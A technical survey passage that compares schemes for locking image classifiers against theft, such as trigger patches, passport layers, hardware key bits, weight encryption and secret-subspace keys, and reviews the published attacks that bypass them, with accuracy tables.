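They did not test this attack. They estimate that the network's last features carry only about 0.1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify which of ten classes a plain image belongs to. But for triggered images, which the finished network classifies correctly 94% of the time, the same method gives only about 0.5 bits, averaged over training. The method therefore probably misses most of the information in the features.

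The version with the extra penalty was designed to resist fine-tuning. After ten passes over 100 plain labelled images, its accuracy on plain images was still below 1%. However, the penalty reduced the rightful user's accuracy from 94.13% to 89.33%. Using only 100 images also makes this a mild test. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests on a network locked by shuffling, fine-tuning on 100 images achieved almost nothing, while 1,000 images brought accuracy to 78%.

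### Reconstructing the trigger

A thief can also search for a trigger without changing the stolen weights. Yang and colleagues first tried Neural Cleanse and PixelBackdoor, two existing tools for finding hidden triggers in suspicious networks. The patterns they found restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 31.10% and 34.77%, respectively. Both tools search for a pattern that pushes every image into one class, whereas this trigger has to make the network put each image in its correct class.

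The team then designed an attack for someone who knows that the network has a lock of this kind but not what the trigger looks like. The attacker's program adjusts two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the pattern replaces the image there:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ

If a pixel is 100, the pattern has 200 and the mask has 0.5, the new value is 150. The program applies the same mask and pattern to many labelled images, calculates which small changes to them would reduce the network's error, makes those changes and repeats. It also penalises the total of the mask, which favours small triggers. This resembles the trained layer that Rusu and colleagues placed in front of a network locked by shuffling, but a patch is much simpler to learn.

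The attack defeated the lock. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger gave 94.26%, slightly more than the real one, although the figure in the paper's text is 91.84%. The mask added up to 3.71, equivalent to fewer than four fully replaced pixels. The real trigger covers nine, so the attack had found a substitute rather than the owner's pattern.

Yang and colleagues took the images for the search from the test set but do not say how many they used, so it is unclear how well the attack would work for a thief with little data. The attack probably needs few images, since a working trigger is only a handful of pixels.

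### What randomised smoothing guarantees and costs

In reply, Yang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, a general defence against adversarial images. The owner adds random noise to all the training images. To classify an image, the program makes many noisy copies of it, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. With so much noise added, a small change to the original image has little effect on the result.

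The method comes with a certificate. If the leading class wins at least a share *p* of the votes, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Suppose colours run from 0 to 1 and a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels changes each of its 27 values by 0.5. Its size is about 2.6, well outside that radius. For the radius to cover this trigger, the leading class would need 99.8% of the votes.

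A certificate of this kind cannot rule out triggers as large as the real one. The real trigger has to turn wrong answers into right ones, so it must be larger than the certified radius of nearly every plain image it unlocks. The certificate also assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues give no certified radii, so the evidence that smoothing works is that their own attack failed once smoothing was applied.

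| Network and images | Unprotected | Real trigger | No trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Smoothed: real trigger | Smoothed: no trigger | Smoothed: reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.06% | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |
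| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.28% | 85.20% | 6.50% | 86.15% | 60.88% | 31.95% | 28.10% |

Smoothing lowers the rightful user's accuracy by about 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10, three times the loss from MaungMaung and Kiya's combined scrambling. On traffic signs the loss is 36 points, which leaves the classifier wrong more than a third of the time. Few owners would sell such a classifier to stop thieves from using it. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the key then raises accuracy by only six points. Using less noise reduces the loss of accuracy but also weakens the protection. At σ = 0.4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.2% with the real trigger and 54.5% with a reconstructed one.

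The attack on the smoothed network was probably not the strongest available. It still favoured small, clean patterns, although Yang and colleagues explain that noisy training makes the network respond to something else. A thief who knew about the smoothing could drop the penalty on size and average each step of the search over many noisy copies. A working pattern must exist, because the owner's device produces one.

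### Locking without retraining

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to insert a lock by editing a few weights by hand. The owner needs no training images and can give every customer a different lock on the same network.

The lock has two parts. A detector neuron responds strongly to one small patch in the corner of the image and hardly at all to anything else. A disruptor spoils the network's answers unless a signal from the detector switches it off.

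To build the detector, the owner replaces the weights of one neuron in an early layer with random ones. The neuron has hundreds of inputs, and natural images almost never produce a combination that matches random weights. A program then adjusts the pixels of the patch until the neuron responds strongly. The owner also edits one channel in each later layer to pass the signal on unchanged.

The simplest disruptor acts on the last layer, where the network adds a bias to each class's score. The owner replaces these biases with random values and sets the weights on the detector's signal so that the signal cancels the change. Suppose a class has a bias of 0.2 and the owner changes it to 9. If the patch produces a signal of 4, the owner sets the weight to (0.2 − 9)/4 = −2.2. With the patch, the effective bias is 9 + 4 × (−2.2) = 0.2. Without it, the signal is zero and the bias stays at 9.

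Sutton and colleagues locked two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and found that the unlocked networks stayed close to their original accuracy. They also proved limits on how often an ordinary image could trigger the detector by chance. One limit depends only on a count of false alarms in a test. If there are none, the limit is about 4.3% with 2,000 samples and about 1% with 50,000. These limits do not cover a thief who searches for a patch or edits the weights.

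Editing the weights looks like a serious threat to the simplest version. Its disruptor adds the same false amounts to the class scores of every plain image, so a thief has to correct only one number per class. The thief needs only biases that work, not the original ones, which Sutton and colleagues argue nobody can recover without knowing the detector's signal. Last-layer biases are often small, so setting them all to zero might restore most of the accuracy, and a few labelled images per class would help to fit better ones.

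The paper recommends using several disguised detectors and disruptors in different places, which would make this harder. It also describes a second lock, with the disruptor in a block that rescales the network's channels. This lock suits networks that detect small objects, because the block averages over the whole image, so the signal from the corner patch reaches every part of it.

The kind of search that defeated the chip-based trigger might not work well here. The detector can output exactly zero on plain images, and then a small change to a patch has no effect that could guide the search. Finding the detector in the model file would be more promising, since the thief could then make a working patch with the owner's own method. Two customers could find it by comparing their files, because most of the weights that differ would belong to the locks. If the owner started from a public network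 without retraining it, one customer could find the detector alone by comparing their file with that network.

The tests of pruning (deleting the least important weights) measure whether the detector still responds to its patch. The mathematical argument about fine-tuning also concerns this response. The response matters to a rightful user, but a thief cares how accurate the network becomes on plain images after retraining.

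The method's clearest advantage is that the owner can issue a new lock at once if a key leaks, whereas a network locked by scrambled images would need retraining.

### Redrawing the image or hiding a key in it

Gao and colleagues avoid a fixed pattern by using an image generator to redraw pictures according to a secret prompt, then blending the result with the original. They do this to 95% of the training images, which keep their true labels, and assign the other 5%, unaltered, to an extra, meaningless class. Across five image collections and four networks, average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.94% to 5.72%, while accuracy on redrawn images was 92.28%. Protection was weakest for the pet images, where accuracy on unaltered images was 11% to 16% when the prompt set a style and 24% to 49% when it added an object to the background.

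The extra class may be easy to get round. On CIFAR-10, the locked networks classified almost no plain images correctly, presumably because they put nearly all of them in that class. A thief could delete the extra class and take the next highest score. Gao and colleagues tested neither this nor fine-tuning. Their results with wrong prompts suggest that both might work, since a network locked with one style still classified an average of 62.82% of pet images correctly when the attacker had redrawn them with guessed prompts.

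When the owner had also loaded a secret set of extra weights into the generator, guessed prompts gave only 6.46%. The team then showed ten leaked redrawn images to GPT-4V, a model that can describe pictures, and asked it to suggest prompts. Its five suggestions averaged 68.48% without the extra weights and 37.19% with them. But a thief with some labelled images could test all five and keep the best, which gave 79.31% without the extra weights and 78.79% with them, so the weights made almost no difference to such a thief.

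Xu and colleagues hide the key in the image itself, as a grid of 256 bits, or 1,024 for larger photographs. A small network called an encoder writes the grid into each image too faintly for a person to see. The owner trains one network to classify images that carry the right key. Two more networks learn to respond as differently from it as possible, one on images without a key and the other on images with a wrong key. A final network learns to imitate all three, including their inner layers, and the customer receives only that one.

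On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 protected this way had an accuracy of 93.15% with the right key, 9.69% with a wrong key and 10.13% with no key. The unprotected network's accuracy was 93.58%. Ten customers' keys did not work on one another's networks. Small errors in the key mattered less on larger photographs, where one wrong bit out of 1,024 lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

The team also fine-tuned the protected networks on 5% to 20% of the original training images, and accuracy stayed well below that of the unprotected network. They did not compare these results with a network trained from scratch.

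In another attack, the thief trained a new image-altering network to replace the encoder. Training on plain images alone gave at most 22.13% accuracy on any dataset. Training on pairs of plain and keyed images gave 16.06% on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 pairs and 56.84% with 5,000. Accuracy was still rising steeply at 5,000 pairs, so that number can't be taken as a safe limit.

### What one leaked image gives away

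An attacker may see a keyed image without having the key, for instance in a log file or on a network connection.

| Scheme | Change to each image | What one leaked keyed image gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The same patch of 3 by 3 pixels | The patch, ready to paste onto other images |
| Sutton and colleagues | The same patch in one corner | The patch, ready to paste onto other images |
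| Chen and Wu, fixed or learned | The same faint pattern everywhere | Almost the whole pattern, if the attacker also has the plain image |
| Chen and Wu, generator | A change computed from nearby pixels | Hundreds of examples of the calculation, if the attacker also has the plain image |
| Gao and colleagues | A new drawing from a secret prompt | A hint of the style, which helps in guessing the prompt |
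| Xu and colleagues | Hidden bits, written differently in each image | Little without the encoder, but possibly the whole key with it |

A patch is the easiest key to steal, because an attacker can copy it from a keyed image without having the plain version. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, having both versions doesn't directly help the attacker, because the difference between them would be wrong for any other image.

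The encoder is the weak point of that scheme. Xu and colleagues give it to every customer but keep private the matching decoder, which reads the key back out of a picture. For at least 97% of test images, the decoder recovered the key with at most one wrong bit, so a single image contains practically the whole key. A disloyal customer could use the encoder to write thousands of random keys into pictures and train a new decoder on the results. If that worked, one leaked image from another customer would reveal that customer's key.

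The customer could also try to find another network's key directly. The encoder is a neural network, so a program could calculate how each bit of the key affects the stolen classifier's error and adjust all the bits together, just as the patch search adjusts pixels. Xu and colleagues' only test of an attacker who has the encoder was to flip random bits of the correct key. An owner could make both attacks harder by training a separate encoder for each customer, which may not require much training, since Xu and colleagues' encoder needed only 2,500 images.

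## Can the key be built into the network's weights or layers?

An owner can put the key inside the network, so that users send ordinary images and there is no keyed image to copy. If the file is stolen, the protection depends mainly on how much of the network's learning the thief can still read. In one test, a lock spoiled the network's answers but left its learned features in place, and 50 labelled images were enough to undo it. Encrypting every weight leaves a thief with almost nothing usable, but the owner's device must decrypt the weights to run the network.

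### Passport layers

Many networks rescale their signals after each convolution. They multiply each channel, which is one of the grids of numbers a layer produces, by a learned scale γ and then add a learned shift β. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Digital Passport*, proposed leaving these numbers out of the file. A passport layer calculates them from the convolution's weights W and a secret input called the passport, which has one part for the scale (P₁) and one for the shift (P₂):

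γ = average(W ∗ P₁)

β = average(W ∗ P₂)

output = γ × (W ∗ *x*) + β

Here *x* is the signal from the previous layer, and ∗ means convolution. Suppose a filter has weights 2 and −1, and P₁ holds the pairs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4) at its two positions. The filter gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 at one position and 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 at the other, so the scale is their average, 0.5. A wrong passport with the pairs (−0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6) gives −0.6 and −0.2, so the scale becomes −0.4 and the channel's signal changes sign.

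The passport was partly a response to a weakness of watermarks. In an ambiguity attack, someone forges a second watermark for a network that already has one, so that a court cannot tell whose is genuine. A forged passport should fail because the network doesn't work with it. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), the second paper by the same researchers, describes three versions. In one, customers receive a passport and need it to run the network, so only this version is a keyed access scheme. In the other two, the owner removes the passport layers before delivery and keeps the passport to prove ownership, so anyone can use the delivered network.

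In the keyed version, a ResNet-18 reached 94.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right passport and about 10% with random passports. An unprotected network reached 94.85%. The extra calculation made the keyed network about 10% slower.

However, the passport's effect does not depend on the image, so a licensed user can calculate every scale and shift once, save them in an ordinary network and give that network away. A thief doesn't need the passport, only a set of scales and shifts that works. In Fan and colleagues' version of AlexNet, an older classifier design, five passport layers would hide 2,304 scales and shifts in a network of about 2.5 million weights.

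Fan and colleagues tested an attack in which the thief had the whole training set, kept the stolen weights fixed and trained only the missing numbers. The thief's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84% with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. A variant in the first paper that calculated only the scale from the passport gave much weaker protection, with the thief reaching almost 92%.

They attribute the thief's difficulty to the signs of the scales. During training, the owner pushes each scale away from zero, towards a sign chosen in advance. If the right value is −0.3 and the thief starts from 1, training must move the scale through zero. Near zero, both the channel's output and the signal that would push the scale further almost disappear, so the scales tend to keep the signs they start with.

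### Replacing the passport layers

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found a way round this. A thief can locate the passport layers easily, because the file lacks the scales and shifts that an ordinary network would have there. The attack puts ordinary layers in those places, with every scale set to 1 and every shift to 0. It then adds a small two-layer network that reads all the scales of a layer together and calculates a correction to each one:

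new scales = scales + A₂ × f(A₁ × scales + *b*₁) + *b*₂

A₁, A₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are new numbers, and f is a function similar to ReLU. The correction can move a scale from positive to negative without the slow passage through zero. The thief trains these numbers along with the scales and shifts on labelled images, and leaves all the stolen weights unchanged.

The table compares this attack with training the scales and shifts directly.

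| Network and images | Real passport | Direct, 1,000 images | With the added network, 1,000 images | Direct, 5,000 images | With the added network, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 64.82% | 84.22% | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.05% | 53.91% | 70.12% | 70.73% | 73.26% |

The attack worked less well on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. With a tenth of the training data, it reached 47.85% accuracy on a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers, while the real passport gave 55.43%. Direct training reached only 24.93%.

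In those tests, the thief's images came from the owner's training set. Chen and colleagues also trained a network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with the other 10,000. The network reached 92.17% accuracy with the forged scales, compared with 93.12% with the real passport. More than 90% of the forged scales had the opposite sign to the real ones. This means several sets of scales work, and a thief does not need to find the owner's.

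They give no baseline trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the stolen weights may have helped very little, since Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained ResNet-18 copies from public ImageNet weights and reached 92.01% with 10,000 images. The CIFAR-100 result is more worrying for an owner, because a thief who started from public weights with a thousand images, only ten per class, would probably fall well short of 70%.

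The paper suggests two possible remedies. A secret key could determine where the passport layers go, or the passport could act on the signals instead of the weights. Hiding the layers' positions would help only if the file no longer showed which layers had missing numbers.

### Key bits in the processor

HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network, is the scheme with the customised processor described earlier. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, introduced it. If a neuron's weighted sum is *z* and its key bit is *k*, the neuron's output is

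output = f((−1)^*k* × *z*)

where f is the usual function between layers, such as ReLU. Suppose the weighted sum is 3. With a key bit of 0, ReLU receives 3 and passes it on. With a key bit of 1, it receives −3 and returns 0.

The owner trains the network with the key bits already in place. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) calls this key-dependent backpropagation. The calculation that adjusts the weights accounts for the sign flips, so the resulting weights suit one key. An ordinary processor runs the network as if every key bit were 0, so it gets the wrong sign for many neurons.

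The lock hides very little information. Flipping the sign of a weighted sum has the same effect as flipping the sign of every weight in it, so each neuron's weights in the file are correct except that all their signs may be flipped. A thief who learned the key bits could correct the signs in the file and run the network anywhere.

Finding those bits resembles sign recovery, the last step in attacks that reconstruct a network's weights from its answers, except that here the thief already has the rest of the network. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents an attack that combines algebra with training to extract HPNN's key values step by step from inputs and outputs, and includes a check that they are correct. The attacker needs correct answers to compare with, so the method suits a disloyal user with an authorised chip better than a thief who has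 only the file.

A thief without such a chip can fine-tune the stolen network. With a tenth of the training data, this attack restored HPNN networks to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, and to 78.53% on CIFAR-10. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) cites these figures from the HPNN paper as evidence that the lock is weak, but the figures don't show this without a comparison to networks trained from scratch on the same data. The ResNet-18 copies trained from public weights exceeded 78.53% with only 1,000 images, while the attack on CIFAR-10 used 5,000, so a thief might have gained nothing by using the HPNN file. Fashion-MNIST is easy enough that a small new network would probably also reach 82% with 6,000 images.

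With HPNN, the owner must choose the key before training, so the scheme can't lock a finished network without further training. *RBNN* (2021) points out that HPNN also needs secure storage for its key, which cheaper phones may lack. It proposes deriving the key from manufacturing differences in a device's memory. *Older and Wiser* (2024) uses the ageing of transistors to make authorised chips behave differently from others.

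### Encrypting every weight

Deep-Lock works on any trained network and changes all of its weights. The owner chooses a master key, and a standard procedure called a key schedule expands it into a separate key for each weight. The scheme then combines each weight *w* with its own key *k* and looks up the result in a substitution box, a fixed table that replaces each number with another:

locked weight = S(*w* ⊕ *k*)

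*w* = S⁻¹(locked weight) ⊕ *k*

The symbol ⊕ means "flip the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1", and S⁻¹ is the same table read backwards. For example, if one byte of a weight is 90 (01011010 in binary) and the key is 9 (00001001), combining them gives 83 (01010011). Alam and colleagues use the table from AES, a widely used cipher. That table replaces 83 with 237. To unlock the byte, the device looks up 237 in reverse to get 83, then combines 83 with 9 to recover 90.

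The locked networks kept their full accuracy with the right key, but their average accuracy over 100 random wrong keys was at chance. Fine-tuning also left accuracy at chance on all three datasets tested, even with a tenth of the training data.

Fine-tuning a stolen network depends on its weights already detecting edges and shapes. Good encryption removes any visible relation between each stored weight and its original value, so neighbouring weights no longer form working filters that fine-tuning could adjust.

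The encrypted weights may even be a worse starting point than random ones. If the file stores each weight as a 32-bit number, as is usual, more than a third of all bit patterns represent numbers larger than a billion in magnitude, and ordinary training is likely to fail from such values. A thief could instead start from small random weights and reach the from-scratch baseline. No protection applied to the weights can keep a thief below that baseline. The test therefore supports the claim that the encrypted weights are worthless, but it does not show that the thief is limited to chance accuracy.

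As with any encrypted model file, the device must decrypt the weights to run the network, and a thief can copy them then. Deep-Lock requires the master key for every query and decrypts the weights each time, which Alam and colleagues argue never leaves the unlocked network in memory. But the processor still needs each weight unencrypted to multiply by it. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* describes attacks that steal weights by monitoring the bus, which carries data between memory and the processor.

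Repeated decryption also takes time. The delay was small for the two smallest networks but noticeable for the CIFAR-10 network, which has 1.25 million weights, about a twentieth as many as a ResNet-50. The researchers ran the steps one after another in software and expect dedicated hardware to be much faster.

A thief who knows a few of the unencrypted weights might be able to recover the rest. The substitution table is public, so anyone who has both the encrypted and unencrypted forms of a weight can calculate its key. In the example, using the table in reverse turns 237 into 83, and combining that with the original 90 gives the key, 9. The AES key schedule is also reversible, so with 128-bit keys, 16 consecutive key bytes can be enough to work back to the master key and decrypt all the weights. A thief might get the unencrypted weights by briefly reading the device's memory. If the owner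 had built the classifier on a public network and left some layers unchanged, the thief could download those layers. Alam and colleagues tested fine-tuning but not this attack. A modern cipher used in a standard way would resist it, because such ciphers are designed to protect the key even when an attacker knows some of the original data.

### Keys drawn from a secret subspace

SpanKey, Yan's scheme, leaves the weights readable and changes the signals that pass through the network. The owner keeps a few secret vectors, which are lists of numbers, as the rows of a table B. For each use, the program picks random multipliers α and adds up the rows in those proportions to make a key:

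*k* = αB

Suppose B has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Multiplying them by 2 and 3 and adding the results gives the key (2, 3, 1). In every key made this way, the third number equals twice the first minus the second. These keys form a subspace. A key picked at random, such as (2, 3, −5), almost never follows this rule. Keys in a real network are much longer. If B has 8 rows and each key has 800 numbers, on average 99% of a random key's squared length lies in directions that no valid key uses.

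The program then injects the key into the signal *h* at one or more layers, by addition or multiplication:

*h*′ = *h* + γ*k*

*h*′ = *h* × (1 + γ tanh(*k*))

Here γ sets the strength of the injection, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. With a signal of 4, a key value of 2 and γ at 0.5, addition gives 5 and multiplication gives about 5.9.

Injecting a key into the network does not create a lock unless the owner also trains the network to fail with wrong keys. Yan first trained networks using only valid keys. On MNIST, accuracy was about 99% with a valid key, a wrong key or no key. On CIFAR-10, a wrong additive key cut accuracy from 84.4% to 31.7%, but using no key also gave 84.4%, so a thief could skip the injection step.

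Yan calls the cause key absorption. During training, each valid key disturbs the signal differently but carries no information about the image, so the network classifies more images correctly if its later layers become less sensitive to the disturbance. This also makes those layers less sensitive to wrong keys, because training doesn't reward the network for answering incorrectly when the key is wrong.

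A simplified formula shows how quickly the lock disappears. Let M be the right class's lead over a rival class, and let σ measure how strongly the key can change that lead. The chance that a random wrong key reverses the lead is

Φ(−M / (γσ))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. With a lead of 2, γ at 0.5 and σ at 4, the chance is Φ(−1), or about 16%. If training reduces σ to 1, it falls to Φ(−4), or about 0.003%. The formula assumes that small changes in the signal have proportional effects on the scores, which is only roughly true in a deep network.

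### A class for wrong keys

The remedy is to include wrong keys in training. Yan compared three ways of doing this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first rewarded the network for spreading its confidence evenly across the classes when the key was wrong. The second required the true class to score lower with a wrong key than with a valid one. The third added an eleventh class, "reject", and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong.

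| Training | Valid key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid keys only | 89.8% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Evenly spread confidences | 79.2% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| Lower score for the true class | 90.1% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Reject class | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reject class worked far better because it hardly conflicts with the main task. Spreading the confidences evenly requires the same layers to produce confident answers with the right key and flat ones with a wrong key, which lowered the rightful user's accuracy by about ten points. With a reject class, the network only has to make one extra score very high when the key is wrong. Each training step on a wrong key raises that score in proportion to how far the reject class's confidence is below 1, so a confidence of 0.1 gives an increase proportional to 0.9.

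The scheme also depended on the hidden rule behind the keys. When Yan drew both valid and wrong keys from the same random source, the network could not distinguish them. Accuracy was 89.5% with valid keys and 89.4% with wrong ones, and the network never output the reject class. The scheme also worked on a small vision transformer, which rejected every wrong key, but its accuracy with a valid key was only 75.5%. Yan estimates that the same network without the lock would have reached 80% to 84% after equally short training.

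The zeros in the table may overstate the protection. When "reject" comes top, the other classes may still be in the right order, as with the extra class in Gao and colleagues' scheme. Suppose the network is given a cat picture and scores cat 6, dog 3, truck 1 and reject 16. The three ordinary classes together get less than 0.01% of the confidence, but a thief who deletes the reject class still gets "cat".

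Another of Yan's experiments, which moved the reject signal to an output separate from the ten ordinary classes, suggests that this could happen. With wrong keys, the separate output gave a rejection probability of about 0.98. But the ten class scores still gave the right answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% with valid keys, so a thief could ignore the reject signal and use the class scores.

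### Hiding an answer and removing a feature

Yan's attack on the MNIST network, described earlier, shows that locking a network's answers can leave much of what it learned usable. Without the key, the stolen network rejected 99.2% of images and labelled 0.9% correctly. The thief deleted the reject class, kept the rest of the last layer as a starting point and trained on 50 labelled images, about five per digit. Ten passes over these images restored accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch. The thief did not need to know the secret vectors, the injection strength or the layers where the key acted.

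Accuracy was also 97.9% when the thief froze every layer except the last. The earlier layers must have turned plain images into features that separate the ten digits, even though the network did not output the correct labels. Retraining the last layer taklittle data because it has few weights. In a ten-class ResNet-18, it has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights and biases.

Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of several locks that use triggers. They argue that these locks mainly change how the last one or two layers divide up the classes. The earlier layers produce almost the same features for authorised and unauthorised images, so fine-tuning can break the lock. The network that AprilPyone and Kiya locked by shuffling its last feature map had the same weakness. Xu and colleagues' own scheme trains several layers, from early to late, to respond differently to the two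 kinds of image.

Yan argues that SpanKey alters the features, because the attack that kept only the first stage of the stolen network did worse than training a new network from scratch. But removing most of the network would probably damage an unlocked network too, and Yan did not make that comparison. MNIST is also very easy, and Yan did not repeat the attacks on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown how many images a thief would need for a harder dataset.

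An owner can test for this weakness before release by freezing the locked network, training a new last layer on a few hundred plain images, and then doing the same with a public network. If the locked network does much better, it still contains useful features.

Yan accepts that the scheme fails against a thief who has the weights and a little labelled data. The paper recommends using it to control access to a running service, with a limit on queries so that nobody can work out the secret subspace from the answers.

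### Withholding the most important weights

Other schemes replace some of the learned weights in the file with wrong values. The key lists the positions of those weights and their correct values, for example 0.8 for weight 17 and −1.1 for weight 203. An authorised device uses the key to restore the correct values.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares three such schemes. AdvParams makes small changes to selected weights, chosen to do as much damage as possible. NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to decide which weights to keep secret. CoreLocker disables the channels that most influence the answer. All three rely on a small share of a network's weights having a large effect on its output.

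These locks can stop working when the owner updates the network. Fine-tuning it for a new customer changes all the weights, and the unlocked part can learn to work without the missing values. The owner then has to choose a new key, lock the network again and send out the whole file.

AdaLoc uses some of the network's own weights as the key and confines every update to them. The owner adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and selects the 5% of neurons with the highest totals. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5, −2 and 1 has a total of 3.5. The original weights of the selected neurons become the key, and zeros replace them in the model file. For each update, the owner trains only these neurons and sends their new weights to authorised users, so the rest of the file never changes.

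Training so few neurons was enough to learn new tasks. A DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet reached 81.14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 this way, compared with 81.97% when all its weights were trained. Training a random 5% of neurons gave 51.90%, and training the 5% with the smallest weights gave 28.42%.

Wang and colleagues tested each scheme by locking a ResNet-152 classifier of MNIST digits with it and then updating the classifier for other datasets. The table gives accuracy without the key, with the authorised user's accuracy in brackets.

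| Scheme | MNIST, before the update | Updated for Fashion-MNIST | Updated for CIFAR-10 | Updated for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10.62% (98.29%) | 87.19% (93.07%) | 91.80% (94.27%) | 87.01% (87.35%) |
| NNSplitter | 10.00% (98.29%) | 90.29% (93.07%) | 93.40% (94.27%) | 86.20% (87.35%) |
| CoreLocker | 10.00% (98.29%) | 81.71% (93.07%) | 80.07% (94.27%) | 76.26% (87.35%) |
| AdaLoc | 10.00% (98.29%) | 10.01% (92.60%) | 10.00% (91.26%) | 1.02% (88.88%) |

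The older schemes locked the original network well but almost stopped working when an owner updated the network and kept the old lock. These figures don't show that a thief with a few images could break the lock the same way, and an owner could lock the updated network again.

AdaLoc's advantage comes largely from its design. The weights outside the key never change during an update, so those weights contain nothing learned from the new images. AdaLoc therefore removes the features learned from those images instead of just hiding the answers.

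The paper also gives a mathematical reason why removing the key disables the network. If each layer loses the largest 5% of its weights, an upper limit on how much the outputs vary falls by at least 5% per layer. After 20 layers, the limit is at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its original value. But a network with smaller outputs can still classify correctly, because halving every class score doesn't change which class scores highest. The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence than the formula that removing the key disables the network.

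### Attacking the scheme that survives updates

Wang and colleagues also tested an attack in which a thief fine-tunes the locked file with 20% of the training data. The thief's highest accuracy was 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. They take this as a sign that the lock resists fine-tuning, but they don't compare these results with training a network from scratch.

The results are too low to be a fair measure of what a thief could do. Twenty per cent of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images, and in the copying experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, a small network that started from random weights reached 50.41% with 1,000. A thief who deleted the stolen file and trained a new network would have done much better than the attack in the paper. The attack may have done badly because its training settings were poor, or because the zeros blocked the signals that training relies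 on.

A better attack would start from the zeros, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can see which weights are missing. A thief could replace the zeros with small random numbers and train only those neurons. The paper's results show that these neurons can learn a new task almost as well as the whole network, although the owner starts from trained values and the thief would not. The researchers did not test this attack, and they say their analysis does not cover attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

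All the image classifiers in the paper started from public ImageNet weights. If an owner adapts such a network by training only the key, the other 95% of the neurons stay as they were in the public version. A thief who recognised that version could download it and fill in the missing values without guessing them. The result would be a working network, but it would be identical to the public one. The thief would still need labelled images to teach it the owner's task, and would have gained nothing from the stolen file.

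## Does a key stop an attacker who can send queries?

A key can stop an attacker who receives only a locked classifier's wrong answers, because a faithful copy of those answers is wrong too. It probably does very little against someone who receives correct answers, such as a paying user with a key or a caller whose images the service keys automatically. Researchers have tested the first kind of attacker but almost never the second. An attacker who sees images both before and after keying is even more dangerous, and can work out some keys from a single before-and-after pair.

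### How LymphNode locks a classifier

LymphNode, a scheme by Pei and colleagues, is designed to stop attackers who can query a device without limit. The owner adds a fixed pattern of noise to the signals inside a trained network, without retraining it. The noise stays on unless the input image carries a hidden credential.

To decide where the noise goes, the owner runs a few images through the network and measures how strongly the error depends on each channel's weights. The noise goes into the channels with the strongest effect:

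locked signal = F + M × Δ

F is the normal signal, M is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for the others, and Δ is the noise. A program adjusts Δ, within a size limit, to make the network wrong as often as possible. Between 50 and 100 images were enough to tune the noise, and noise tuned on CIFAR-10 also disabled a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Accuracy on ordinary images falls sharply as noise is added to more channels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still labelled 88.6% of these images correctly with noise in 20% of the channels, but only 36.4% with noise in 40% and 13.6% with noise in 60%, while accuracy on images with the credential stayed at 94.5%. Random noise under the same size limit, in the same 60% of channels, left accuracy at 85.4%, so most of the drop comes from tuning the noise.

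The credential is a secret row of 32 bits. The network reads each bit from one value *y* in the output of its first convolutional layer:

bit = ⌊|*y*| × 64⌋ mod 2

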